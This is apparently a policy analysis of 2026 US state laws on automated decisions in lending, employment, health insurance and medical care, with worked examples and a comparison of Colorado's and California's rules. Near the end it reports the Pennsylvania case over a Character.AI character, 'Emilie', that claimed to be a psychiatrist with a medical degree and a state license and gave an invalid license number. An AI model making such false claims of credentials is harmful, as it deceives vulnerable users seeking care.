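The attorney general's office has since adopted final rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2 that the rules expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The August definition named neither, though one of its examples involved a debt sent to collections. The adopted rules also set out when a business may decline a request for human review, and they clarify the state's separate chatbot act. PYMNTS leads with these points rather than the presumption,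 so lenders should check the adopted wording before they rely on the October version. The adoption also removes the doubt about the act's January start, which Davis Polk had said depended on the attorney general finishing the rules in time.

#### A loan officer who agrees with the score

A loan officer at a credit union might use software that gives an applicant 41 out of 100 and recommends refusal. She sees the score, then reads the applicant's pay records, bank statements and debts, concludes that the applicant cannot afford the payments, and refuses the loan. She would have done the same without the software.

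The presumption applies to her because the score was about this applicant, she saw it before she decided, and her decision matched it. Under Standard 1 she would have some difficulty, because she cannot show that she made up her mind before seeing the score. The credit union would need a documented cut-off that the applicant failed, such as a limit on debt relative to income, or other persuasive evidence that she decided independently. It could easily have created that evidence by hiding the score until she had entered her own decision.

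Under Standard 2 her file should be enough. It shows that she studied substantial information besides the score and that this information supported a refusal, and the credit union can show that she had the authority and knowledge to decide. If the file contained only the score, the credit union would probably lose the argument even if she had done the same review. Fisher Phillips gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. That recruiter would have little to offer in rebuttal.

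If the credit union cannot rebut the presumption, it must give the applicant the explanation and the accompanying rights. Federal law already requires it to send a notice, so the main extra burden is a second officer's review if the applicant asks for one. The same presumption would have applied if the score had been high and the officer had approved the loan, but there would have been no adverse outcome to explain or review.

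#### The Chamber's objection

The Chamber objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". By design, it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same result as the software on independent grounds, so the Chamber argues that it penalizes accuracy. Crenshaw adds that the presumption weakens the incentive to have humans review decisions and ignores the act's requirement that the output affect the outcome.

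The statistical point has some merit. Suppose careful loan officers working without the score would agree with it in 90 cases out of 100, while officers who merely copy it agree in all 100. An officer who copies is then only about 1.1 times as likely as a careful one to agree in any given case, so a single agreement is very weak evidence of copying. The evidence gets weaker as the software improves and careful officers agree with it more often.

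The test can also miss real influence. Suppose the software recommends refusing a loan, and the officer, worried by the score, approves it at 14 percent interest instead of 9. The outcome does not match the recommendation, so the credit union could argue that the presumption never arises. The state would then have to prove that the score influenced the decision.

But agreement alone does not trigger the presumption. The decision-maker must also have seen the output or worked from data that the system had screened, and people who see a number before forming a view can seldom tell how much it influenced them. The credit union also holds the file, the system logs and the officer's notes, while the applicant has only a letter, so it makes sense to ask the credit union to produce the evidence. The incentive argument is weak under Standard 2 because a real human review is the best way to rebut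 the presumption. The act counts scoring and recommending among the ways that an output can affect an outcome, so it does not clearly require proof that the result would otherwise have been different.

The Chamber would drop the matching test and ask instead whether the decision-maker had authority and understanding and had independently reviewed other information. Largely the same facts already rebut the presumption, so the practical difference is who has to prove them. That will often decide the case when the dispute is over what one officer was thinking at the time.

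The Chamber also wants the act to exclude simple if-then cut-offs, since such tools exercise no discretion. It objects that the October draft still required businesses to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, and to disclose final scores on request. It argues that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud model operates. That is a serious concern for fraud detection, but a less convincing one for ordinary credit decisions, because a person can hardly contest a score without knowing what it was.

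#### The case for stronger rules

Consumer groups think the draft rules are too weak. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments on October 26 that called the rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified the same day that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

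For example, under Standard 2, a lender could instruct its officers to add a paragraph on income and debts to every file, whether or not they had thought about either. The paragraph would look like evidence of an independent review. Apart from a general notice on a website, an applicant who never received an explanation would have no reason to suspect that software was involved. The lender itself initially decides whether it has rebutted the presumption. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and that office will rarely see a business's files unless someone complains. Standard 1 would have been harder to satisfy with stock paragraphs because it depends on signs that the decision-maker worked without the software's output.

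### How California's rules compare

California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. Businesses must comply with these rules from the same day as Colorado's act, but the rules cover far fewer decisions. The comparison below draws on Zweifel-Keegan's account.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Deployers of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, or data on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data |
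| Trigger | The output materially influences the decision | The business uses the output to decide without human involvement |
| Fields | Education, employment, housing, finance, health care, insurance, essential government services and benefits | Education, employment, housing, finance, health care |
| Outcomes | Access, eligibility, selection, pay, and some prices and terms | Provision or denial of a service |
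| Before use | Short public notice | Detailed notice, including any right to opt out |
| Afterwards | Explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction, and human review where commercially reasonable | Access to information about the decision; an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

The biggest difference between the Colorado and California rules is what triggers them. California counts a human as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The loan officer at the credit union meets all three conditions, so the California rules don't cover her decision and there is no presumption to rebut. Trade groups want Colorado's trigger to be closer to California's. In its July comments, CCIA (2026) contrasted Colorado's low threshold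 with California's requirement that technology "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* similarly objected that Colorado's definitions were broader than those in California, Connecticut and Europe.

Standard 2 partly meets their request, since it too covers the reviewer's authority, understanding and use of other information. A gap remains when people and software share a decision. Suppose a private school gives equal weight to an automated score and to its interviewers' marks. If the staff who decide understand the score and have authority to depart from it, California's rules don't apply. Colorado's act does, because the score is a substantial factor and the interviews do not play a significantly larger role than the score.

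For the decisions they cover, California's rules protect individuals more in some respects. A business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human, while Colorado has no opt-out. California's requirement has exceptions, including one for tools used solely to assess how well an applicant would perform, provided they work for that purpose and do not discriminate unlawfully. Colorado's act also applies to several kinds of data that California exempts. For that reason, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will shape AI policy more generally.

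## Employers' use of AI in hiring, discipline and layoffs

Colorado's act covers employment along with lending, housing and other fields. Several other laws apply only to employers, and together they impose four duties. An employer may have to tell people that it uses AI, have the tool audited for bias, accept liability for discriminatory results, or keep a human involved in the decision. Meeting one duty does not satisfy another. If the furniture retailer tells every applicant about its ranking tool, but the tool rejects women at twice the rate of men, the retailer has given proper notice and may still be liable for discrimination.

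| Duty | Main law | Decisions covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | Hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal | October 1, 2027, for tools deployed from that day |
| Notice, and liability for discriminatory effects | Illinois, House Bill 3773 | Recruitment through dismissal | January 1, 2026 |
| Bias audit | New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | 2023 |
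| Human corroboration | California, Senate Bill 947 | Discipline and dismissal | July 1, 2027 |

### Notice to applicants and employees

Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), in late May 2026. Most of the act covers other subjects, but its notice rules apply when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that it "meaningfully alters the outcome". The rules can cover software that recommends dismissing a worker, but they exclude decisions about scheduling, productivity monitoring and workplace safety.

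The employer must give written notice before it makes the decision. The notice must name the tool, give the employer's contact details, and explain the tool's purpose, the kind of decision, the personal data involved, where those data come from and how the tool will assess them. The "substantial factor" test is hard for an employer to rely on because nobody knows beforehand whether a score will alter the outcome, so a cautious employer will notify everyone the tool assesses. The vendor must supply the information the employer needs, and can agree by contract to take over the employer's notice duties.

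These rules require nothing more after the decision. A rejected applicant will know the tool's trade name but will have no right under the rules to see the score, correct the data or ask for human review. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* (2026) lists correction rights and human review among the act's themes, but the employment sections contain neither.

It is also unclear whether the duties cover tools already in use before October 1, 2027. They fall on an employer that "deploys" a tool on or after that date, and the act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use. A retailer that switched its tool on in September 2027 could argue that it never has to notify anyone. But a court might well treat each later use as a deployment, because the retailer's reading would exempt every tool already in service.

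Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use since January 1, 2026, under House Bill 3773, a 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act. The requirement applies to any employer with at least one employee in the state, according to Burke Warren's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026). The law firm includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude among the covered tools. Such chatbots fit the statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers how to generate predictions, content or recommendations (Gage, Evans and colleagues, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*, 2026). A shop manager who asks a chatbot which of two applicants to hire has probably triggered the notice requirement.

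The statute does not specify what the notice must contain or what form it should take. On May 15, the Illinois Department of Human Rights published draft rules to settle this (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026), but on June 2 it withdrew them and canceled the public hearing. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), the agency wanted more time to work with other state bodies and gave no new timetable.

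The withdrawn draft would have required notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, a much lower threshold than Connecticut's. Employers would have had to identify the product and its vendor, the decision and jobs concerned, the tool's purpose and the data it collects. They would also have had to name a contact and mention the right to request a disability accommodation or similar adjustment. They would have had to include this information in handbooks, workplace postings, websites and job advertisements. The withdrawal left Illinois employers with a legal duty to give notice but no official guidance on how to do it. Seyfarth advises them to keep preparing, which is sensible because the statute doesn't specify what a notice must contain, and one with all the draft's elements would be hard to fault.

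### Liability for discriminatory results

House Bill 3773 also forbids employers to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one (Inside Privacy, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment*, 2026). Because the law tests for effect, an employer can break it unintentionally. Suppose the retailer's tool sends 40 of every 100 white applicants to an interview but only 20 of every 100 Black applicants. Even if nobody at the company intended or noticed the gap, it could support a claim in Illinois, though not by itself under Texas's 2025 statute.

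Zip codes are a harder case. A retailer might use them to favor applicants who live near the store because those applicants are late less often. The retailer is not using zip codes as a proxy for race, but the rule on discriminatory effects may still apply if the surrounding neighborhoods are segregated.

The act does not require employers to look for such gaps or take other affirmative steps to prevent discriminatory outcomes, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*. An employer therefore does not violate the act merely by failing to test its software. It still runs a risk, because workers can file a charge with the state or sue in court, according to *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* from SHRM, the professional association for human resources managers.

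Connecticut took a smaller step. Since October 1, 2026, an employer there cannot use its reliance on an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination complaint. The state's human rights commission or a court may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality, how recent it was, its results and how the employer responded. This evidence can help an employer, but one that found a large gap between groups and kept using the tool might be in a weaker position in court than if it had never tested.

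California's civil rights regulations on automated systems in employment have applied since October 1, 2025, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Federal policy is moving the other way. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to rescinding decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. Rescinding them would not change the federal statute, but it would make state laws like Illinois's more important to workers who cannot show that an employer intended to discriminate.

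### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 18 divided by 30, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and go on using the tool. The published figure could help a rejected candidate who sues under ordinary discrimination law. The law does not require audits of tools that recommend discipline or dismissal.

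### California's rule on firing by software

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", addresses discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) applies to public and private employers of any size. It covers computational processes that are based on AI, machine learning, statistics or data analytics, produce a simplified output such as a score or recommendation, and assist or replace human judgment.

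An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

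Which errors a reviewer finds depends on the evidence checked. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because she scanned too few packages. Checking the scan records will catch a counting error, while talking to her supervisor may reveal that her scanner was broken for a week. The act accepts either method. CDF Labor Law tells employers that the reviewer will need to go through evaluations, files, peer reviews and interviews, but the act lists these only as things that corroboration "may include". The act also does not require the reviewer to have special training or to be someone other than the original decision-maker.

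When the employer tells the worker of a decision based primarily on the system, it must also give her a separate written notice in plain language. In the notice, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on the system, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a contact, and explain that it may not retaliate. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used, but she has no right to the underlying records or to an appeal.

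#### "Solely" and "primarily"

The act defines neither word. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted that the 2025 version of the bill also gave no clear guidance on how to distinguish them.

Some cases are easy. If the warehouse software issues dismissals automatically, the employer relies on it solely. If a human resources officer starts from the software's recommendation and confirms it against the worker's file, the employer relies on it primarily. If a supervisor has already documented months of absences and the low score adds little, the employer probably relies on the software neither solely nor primarily, so it does not have to provide corroboration or notice.

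The ban on sole reliance adds little to the corroboration rule, because an employer that dismisses someone on an output alone has also failed to corroborate it. The distinction between primary and lesser reliance matters more, since it determines whether the worker gets a notice. The employer makes the initial judgment about how much it relied on the output, as businesses do under Colorado's act.

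The act partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof. Once the state shows that an employer used an automated system for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. "Deactivation", the usual word for cutting a gig worker off from an app, is left over from earlier drafts, and the rest of the act refers to discipline and termination. An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift when it ends someone's job for a non-disciplinary reason, though the sentence that shifts the burden also mentions termination.

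#### What business and labor got

CalChamber, the business group that led the opposition, objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" that would make compliance difficult, as quoted in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It is right about the undefined standards, and the definition of a system is broad enough to include a fairly simple statistical ranking of salespeople. But an employer unsure whether its reliance is "primary" can corroborate the decision and send the notice anyway, which is a modest burden for something as serious as a dismissal.

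Businesses had already won most of the changes they needed. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, calling its requirement to notify workers before using AI overly burdensome, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). The new bill, SB 947, dropped that requirement, and legislators narrowed it further. An earlier draft required an "independent investigation" even when an output only assisted a decision, and barred employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. Legislators also removed workers' right to sue and replaced a copy of twelve months of data with a description, according to the successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

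The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill, argues that such laws "ensure human control over this technology, limit surveillance, and put workers first". Its case is strongest for dismissals, because a software error can leave someone without income before anyone checks the facts. The federation also cites polls showing broad support but gives no figures. It describes SB 947 as a ban on AI firings without human oversight and corroborating data. This is slightly overstated, since the corroboration rule applies only when the employer relies mainly on the software.

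*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who calls California's package of AI labor laws a breakthrough because there had been "literally no rules of the road" for monitoring and algorithmic management. She overlooks California's civil rights regulations and the Illinois act. However, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that no other state bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

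### A manager who approves everything

Suppose a regional manager at the furniture retailer receives 40 dismissal recommendations from performance software and approves them all in three minutes without opening any files.

The retailer would very probably violate SB 947 once it takes effect. His click adds no information, so the state could argue that the decisions rested solely on the software. If a court decided that his involvement meant the retailer relied on the software primarily rather than solely, the retailer would still have to show corroboration, and the system's own timestamps would make that very difficult. The notices to the 40 workers must also confirm that a human corroborated the output, which would be false. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, or $20,000 if each dismissal counts as one violation. A large retailer might consider that cheaper than hiring reviewers, but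 the state can also seek punitive damages and attorney's fees.

The same conduct could be lawful in Illinois and Connecticut. Neither state's AI employment law sets a minimum for human review, so the retailer would comply if it gave the required notice and the dismissals did not discriminate. The manager's speed would matter mainly as evidence. In Connecticut it would show that the software was a substantial factor, and in either state it would make it hard for the retailer to blame a discriminatory pattern on the manager's independent judgment.

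If the manager were rejecting job applicants instead, SB 947 would not apply. The California privacy agency's rules on decisions without human involvement could apply from January 2027 if the retailer is large enough, because the manager looks only at the output. In New York City, the hiring tool would need an audit regardless of how long he spent on each applicant.

### AI's part in mass layoffs

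Connecticut and California now also require some employers to disclose when AI contributes to mass layoffs. Federal law requires most employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut employer that files such a notice with the state must disclose whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI "or another technological change". The statute does not require employers to distinguish AI from other technology or to make this disclosure to workers.

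Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 951 on the same day as SB 947. It amends the state's layoff notice law, which covers workplaces with 75 or more people. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers must disclose more when AI or other automation causes layoffs "in whole or in substantial part". The notice must give the number, occupations and location of those layoffs, the job functions the employer will automate and the type of technology. It goes to the workers as well as the state, under a heading that identifies it as a technology displacement notice. The state must publish summaries every quarter.

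If a retailer installs a chatbot and lays off 60 of the 80 people at a call center, it has to answer one question in Connecticut and describe the automated work in California. If it instead stops hiring for those jobs and lets people leave over two years, it doesn't have to report anything in either state. California's legislators considered requiring notices of such hiring freezes but chose a study instead, due by January 1, 2028.

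The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee attributed the interest in disclosure to employers increasingly citing AI as a reason for job cuts, while existing law did not require them to identify it. The new notices will help, but employers still choose which reason to report, and they can blame weak sales to avoid bad publicity or credit AI to impress investors.

### Whether there is a second generation of duties

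Illinois, Connecticut and Colorado do not have the "second generation" of AI employment laws that Epstein Becker Green described in July, though the firm mentions all three states. It wrote that states had moved past disclosure in 2026 to laws that require auditing and reporting, and oblige employers to "demonstrate that their AI systems do not produce discriminatory outcomes".

Illinois's liability rule dates from 2024, and the rules its agency proposed in 2026 concerned notice. Connecticut's act is mostly about disclosure. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that it imposes no risk-assessment or internal governance duties on employers. According to Epstein Becker Green's article in National Law Review, a court "may consider" anti-bias testing under the act. Colorado repealed its duty of reasonable care before the duty took effect.

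The claim about reporting has better support in Connecticut's layoff disclosures and the California law that followed in September. California's other new workplace laws restrict particular practices. Assembly Bill 1883, for example, bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect neural data, with an exception for safety, according to Tobey and colleagues. Neither that law nor SB 947 requires a bias audit.

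The firm also has the sequence partly backwards, because New York City passed its audit requirement five years before Connecticut passed its disclosure rules. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects came into force in 2026, which gives employers there a good reason to test their hiring software even though the act does not require them to.

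## Human review in health insurance and medical care

A growing number of states require a clinician to take part in a health insurer's original decision to refuse payment for treatment. California's rule on dismissals similarly requires employers to check a machine's recommendation before they act on it. Colorado's general act, by contrast, offers human review only after a refusal, and only to people who ask for it.

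### Prior authorization and automated denials

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment, test or drug before the patient receives it. The doctor sends a request, and the insurer decides whether the plan covers the service and whether this patient medically needs it. If the insurer refuses, the patient may have to appeal, pay or go without. Insurers have to decide quickly, which makes software attractive. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) gives them three calendar days for an ordinary electronic request and one day for an urgent one.

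Legislators feared that software was deciding which claims to deny and doctors were merely signing off. In a statement on the new law, Washington Senate Democrats (2026) pointed to the insurer Cigna, whose doctors used an algorithm-based process to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They also cited a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which more than 60 percent of physicians worried that insurers' use of AI would increase denials.

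The survey measures what doctors expect rather than what insurers do. The Cigna figures are better evidence, but doctors took part in those denials, at least formally, so a law that only requires a human somewhere in the process would not have prevented them.

### The "sole basis" rule in Iowa and Washington

State laws usually bar insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care. In 2025, four states passed laws on insurers' use of AI, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Nebraska's law used the "sole basis" wording, while Arizona's required a health care provider to review each claim or request independently before the insurer denied it. Becker's Payer's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more, including Iowa's and Washington's.

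| | Iowa, House File 2635 | Washington, Senate Bill 5395 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI may do | Make the initial review, but not be the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade a request on medical necessity | Process and approve requests, but not be the sole means to deny, delay or modify care |
| Who must make a denial | A physician in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting physician, or a comparable professional if the requester is not a physician | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional working within their scope of practice |
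| What the reviewer must consider | Not specified for the first decision; on appeal, medical records and any relevant literature the provider submits | The provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances |
| What the requesting provider receives | Signed, specific reasons, the reviewer's qualifications and an explanation of appeals | The credentials and specialties of the provider who oversaw the decision |
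| Start | July 1, 2026 for the AI rule; January 1, 2027 for the reviewer and his or her written reasons | June 11, 2026 |

Iowa and Washington differ on who may review a request and what the reviewer must consider. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) requires a cardiologist's request to go to a physician trained to treat the patient's condition, but does not expressly require that physician to read the patient's records unless someone appeals. Washington allows a physician from another field to deny the request, but only after considering the patient's history.

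RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* gives July 1 as the effective date for the whole Iowa law, but the rules on reviewers apply only to requests made from January 2027. InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds* describes a ban on using AI to decide whether to deny a request. This overstates the law, because software may still recommend a denial. The same article reports that the bill passed both chambers unanimously and that only health insurers lobbied against it. Washington's bill also passed unanimously.

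Iowa's rule covers downgrades as well as refusals. Changing an urgent request to an ordinary one counts as a downgrade, so software that does this by itself breaks the rule even if the insurer later approves the treatment. Neither state requires a human to check approvals. That makes sense for protecting patients, since a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, whereas patients can lose treatment if a request is wrongly denied.

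Washington also requires the software to use the patient's own history and circumstances and not rely solely on data about a group. Suppose a program predicts that people recovering from knee surgery need an average of two weeks in a rehabilitation center, and recommends refusing a third week to a patient whose wound is infected. If the program used only that average, the insurer would violate the law even if a doctor made the final decision. Insurers must also review the software's accuracy periodically and let the state audit their policies on using it.

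Alabama's Senate Bill 63 has a similar rule on group data and requires insurers to certify each year that they follow it, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The firm also describes an Indiana law on "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. The law bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding without a professional's review of the patient's record. Starting in January 2027, Utah insurers must disclose their use of AI and publish approval and denial statistics, and reviewers must use independent medical judgment.

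The main duties in these laws fall on insurers and the companies that review requests for them. Epstein Becker Green tells health care providers to build human review into their work, but a clinic that requests prior authorization doesn't make the coverage decision. The firm correctly notes that some of these duties already apply, since the Iowa, Washington and Alabama rules on AI were all in effect by October 1. Its claim that health care is the most active area of AI law in 2026 is more doubtful, because Brennen considers companion chatbots the most active area.

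### A doctor who signs 400 denials a day

An insurer's doctor who received 400 denials drafted by software and signed them all in an eight-hour day would have an average of 72 seconds for each one. That is 60 times the 1.2 seconds that the Cigna doctors took on average.

Under Iowa's AI rule, the insurer would argue that the doctor's judgment was a second basis for each denial. The state could reply that a signature adds no basis if the doctor read only the software's draft. The state has the better reading, because the rule concerns the grounds for a decision, not just who approved it. But the state would have to show what the doctor looked at, and the law sets no minimum time for the review.

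From January 2027, the specialty requirement will make mass signing harder because one doctor could not sign denials for heart surgery, oncology and psychiatry requests alike. The insurer could still sort the denials by specialty and have software draft the reasons and the statement of qualifications. A cardiologist might then sign 400 heart cases with complete paperwork but without thinking much about any of them.

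Washington's wording gives the state a much stronger case because it requires the doctor to evaluate the clinical issues by considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor might see in 72 seconds that a request lacks a required test result, but it's hard to believe that all 400 requests were that simple. Nobody could do the required reading in 1.2 seconds, and the insurer's logs would record how long each file was open.

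Yet neither state's AI rule clearly covers what Cigna did. Its doctors denied claims, which are requests for payment usually made after treatment, while both rules are part of provisions on prior authorization. Arizona's law also covers claims. Coverage also depends on the type of software. Iowa's rule applies to systems based on AI, so a simple program that matches diagnosis codes against a list might not be covered. Washington defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, but separately bars "algorithms" from denying care on grounds of medical necessity without human review.

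### Figures on AI use and reversed denials

Washington's law should produce better figures than a single company's record from 2022. By October 1 each year, starting in 2026, larger insurers must tell the insurance commissioner how many requests they approved and denied in the previous plan year, and what percentage of the denials AI "aided". The first reports cover a period before the new rules took effect, so they are a useful baseline.

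The percentage will be hard to interpret because the reporting provision does not define "aided". One insurer might count every request that software sorted, while another might count only those where software recommended denial. The law requires the commissioner to publish trends in total requests, approvals and denials, but does not expressly require publication of the AI percentage.

Insurers must list the ten services in each category with the highest share of requests that they first denied and then approved on appeal. The lists can show where first decisions are least reliable, but not how often insurers reverse denials overall, because they include only the services with the highest shares. Appealed denials are also a poor sample of all denials. If an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 and the insurer reverses 60, it has reversed 60 percent of appealed denials but only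 6 percent of all denials. The patients who did not appeal may have had weak cases, or they may have given up.

### Health plans that state insurance law cannot reach

Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurance company only to run the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), prevents states from regulating these self-insured plans as insurance. If the furniture retailer has such a plan, its workers in Washington may lack the protection of the state's AI rules even if their cards carry a well-known insurer's name. The rules would protect Washington workers whose employer bought a policy from the same insurer. RISE Health notes that one of the 2026 laws explicitly excludes self-insured ERISA plans.

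States also have little power over Medicare, the federal program for older people. Private companies run Medicare Advantage plans under federal rules, which include limits on AI. Holland & Knight describes Alabama's law as largely a copy of those limits, so patients in these plans may already have similar protection under the federal rules.

States help run Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Washington's legislature left Medicaid's managed care companies out of the 2026 act but declared that it intends to include them "as soon as feasible". Iowa's reviewer rules cover plans for public employees but exclude several other kinds of insurance, including dental, vision and workers' compensation.

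### When AI writes to a patient

Some states require health care organizations to tell patients when AI generated or "substantially drafted" a message and to give them a way to reach a human, according to Epstein Becker Green. Unlike the insurance rules, these laws apply to clinics and doctors' offices.

In a common case, a nurse asks a program to draft a reply about a blood test, changes two words and sends it. The software substantially drafted that message, so by the firm's description the clinic must disclose its use. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in 2025, is more lenient. It exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, and it covers clinical information but not appointment reminders or bills. A clinic there can avoid the notice by having the nurse read the draft carefully, which probably helps the patient more than a disclaimer would.

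The firm describes these laws as a second wave in 2026 and names California, Colorado and New York, but it cites no statute. Steptoe's selective tracker listed no health care AI law enacted in California or New York during the 2026 session by August 3. It also listed an Illinois bill as failed. That bill would have required many licensed professionals to disclose when a paying client was dealing with AI.

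### AI that poses as a doctor or therapist

States license doctors and therapists so that patients can rely on their training and complain to a board if something goes wrong, but a chatbot has no license that a board could revoke. California's Assembly Bill 489, passed in 2025, bars AI products from implying that a licensed person is providing the care or advice. Illinois went further that year and banned using AI to provide therapy, while letting licensed therapists use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Brennen found that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states were acting on AI in mental health and professional licensing in 2026.

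#### The "Emilie" case

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board used a much older kind of law to sue Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, for practicing medicine without a license. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

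The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania license, and gave an invalid license number.

The board wants an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct, and doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. The state's Medical Practice Act forbids attempts to offer medical services as well as actual practice. That helps the board because the chatbot offered an assessment but the petition does not allege that it completed one.

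The company has two plausible defenses. It could argue that Emilie was role-play and that software cannot practice medicine. The character's description reads like the opening of a story, but a false license number given in answer to a direct question is harder to excuse as fiction. The company could also invoke the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Newsday expects such cases to test this issue. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, so this defense might cover the description, but it is weaker for the replies because the company's own model generated them.

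The parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Their theory is broader than Pennsylvania's, which rests on a chatbot character that posed as a doctor. If courts accept the parents' theory, detailed medical advice could be unlawful even from a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor.

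Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, before any reported ruling on the injunction. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any buyer should remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their filing still described Pennsylvania's case as an allegation. The notice reserved the states' right to object to a sale but was not yet a formal objection.

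Character.AI announced on December 2 that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid was worth more than $32 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives December 7 and 8 as the dates of the hearing on whether to approve the sale.

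The company is asking to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Even if the court agrees, the buyer would still have to follow Pennsylvania's licensing law. If characters like Emilie stay on the service and keep claiming medical licenses, the board could sue the new owner.

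## Companion chatbots and the protection of minors

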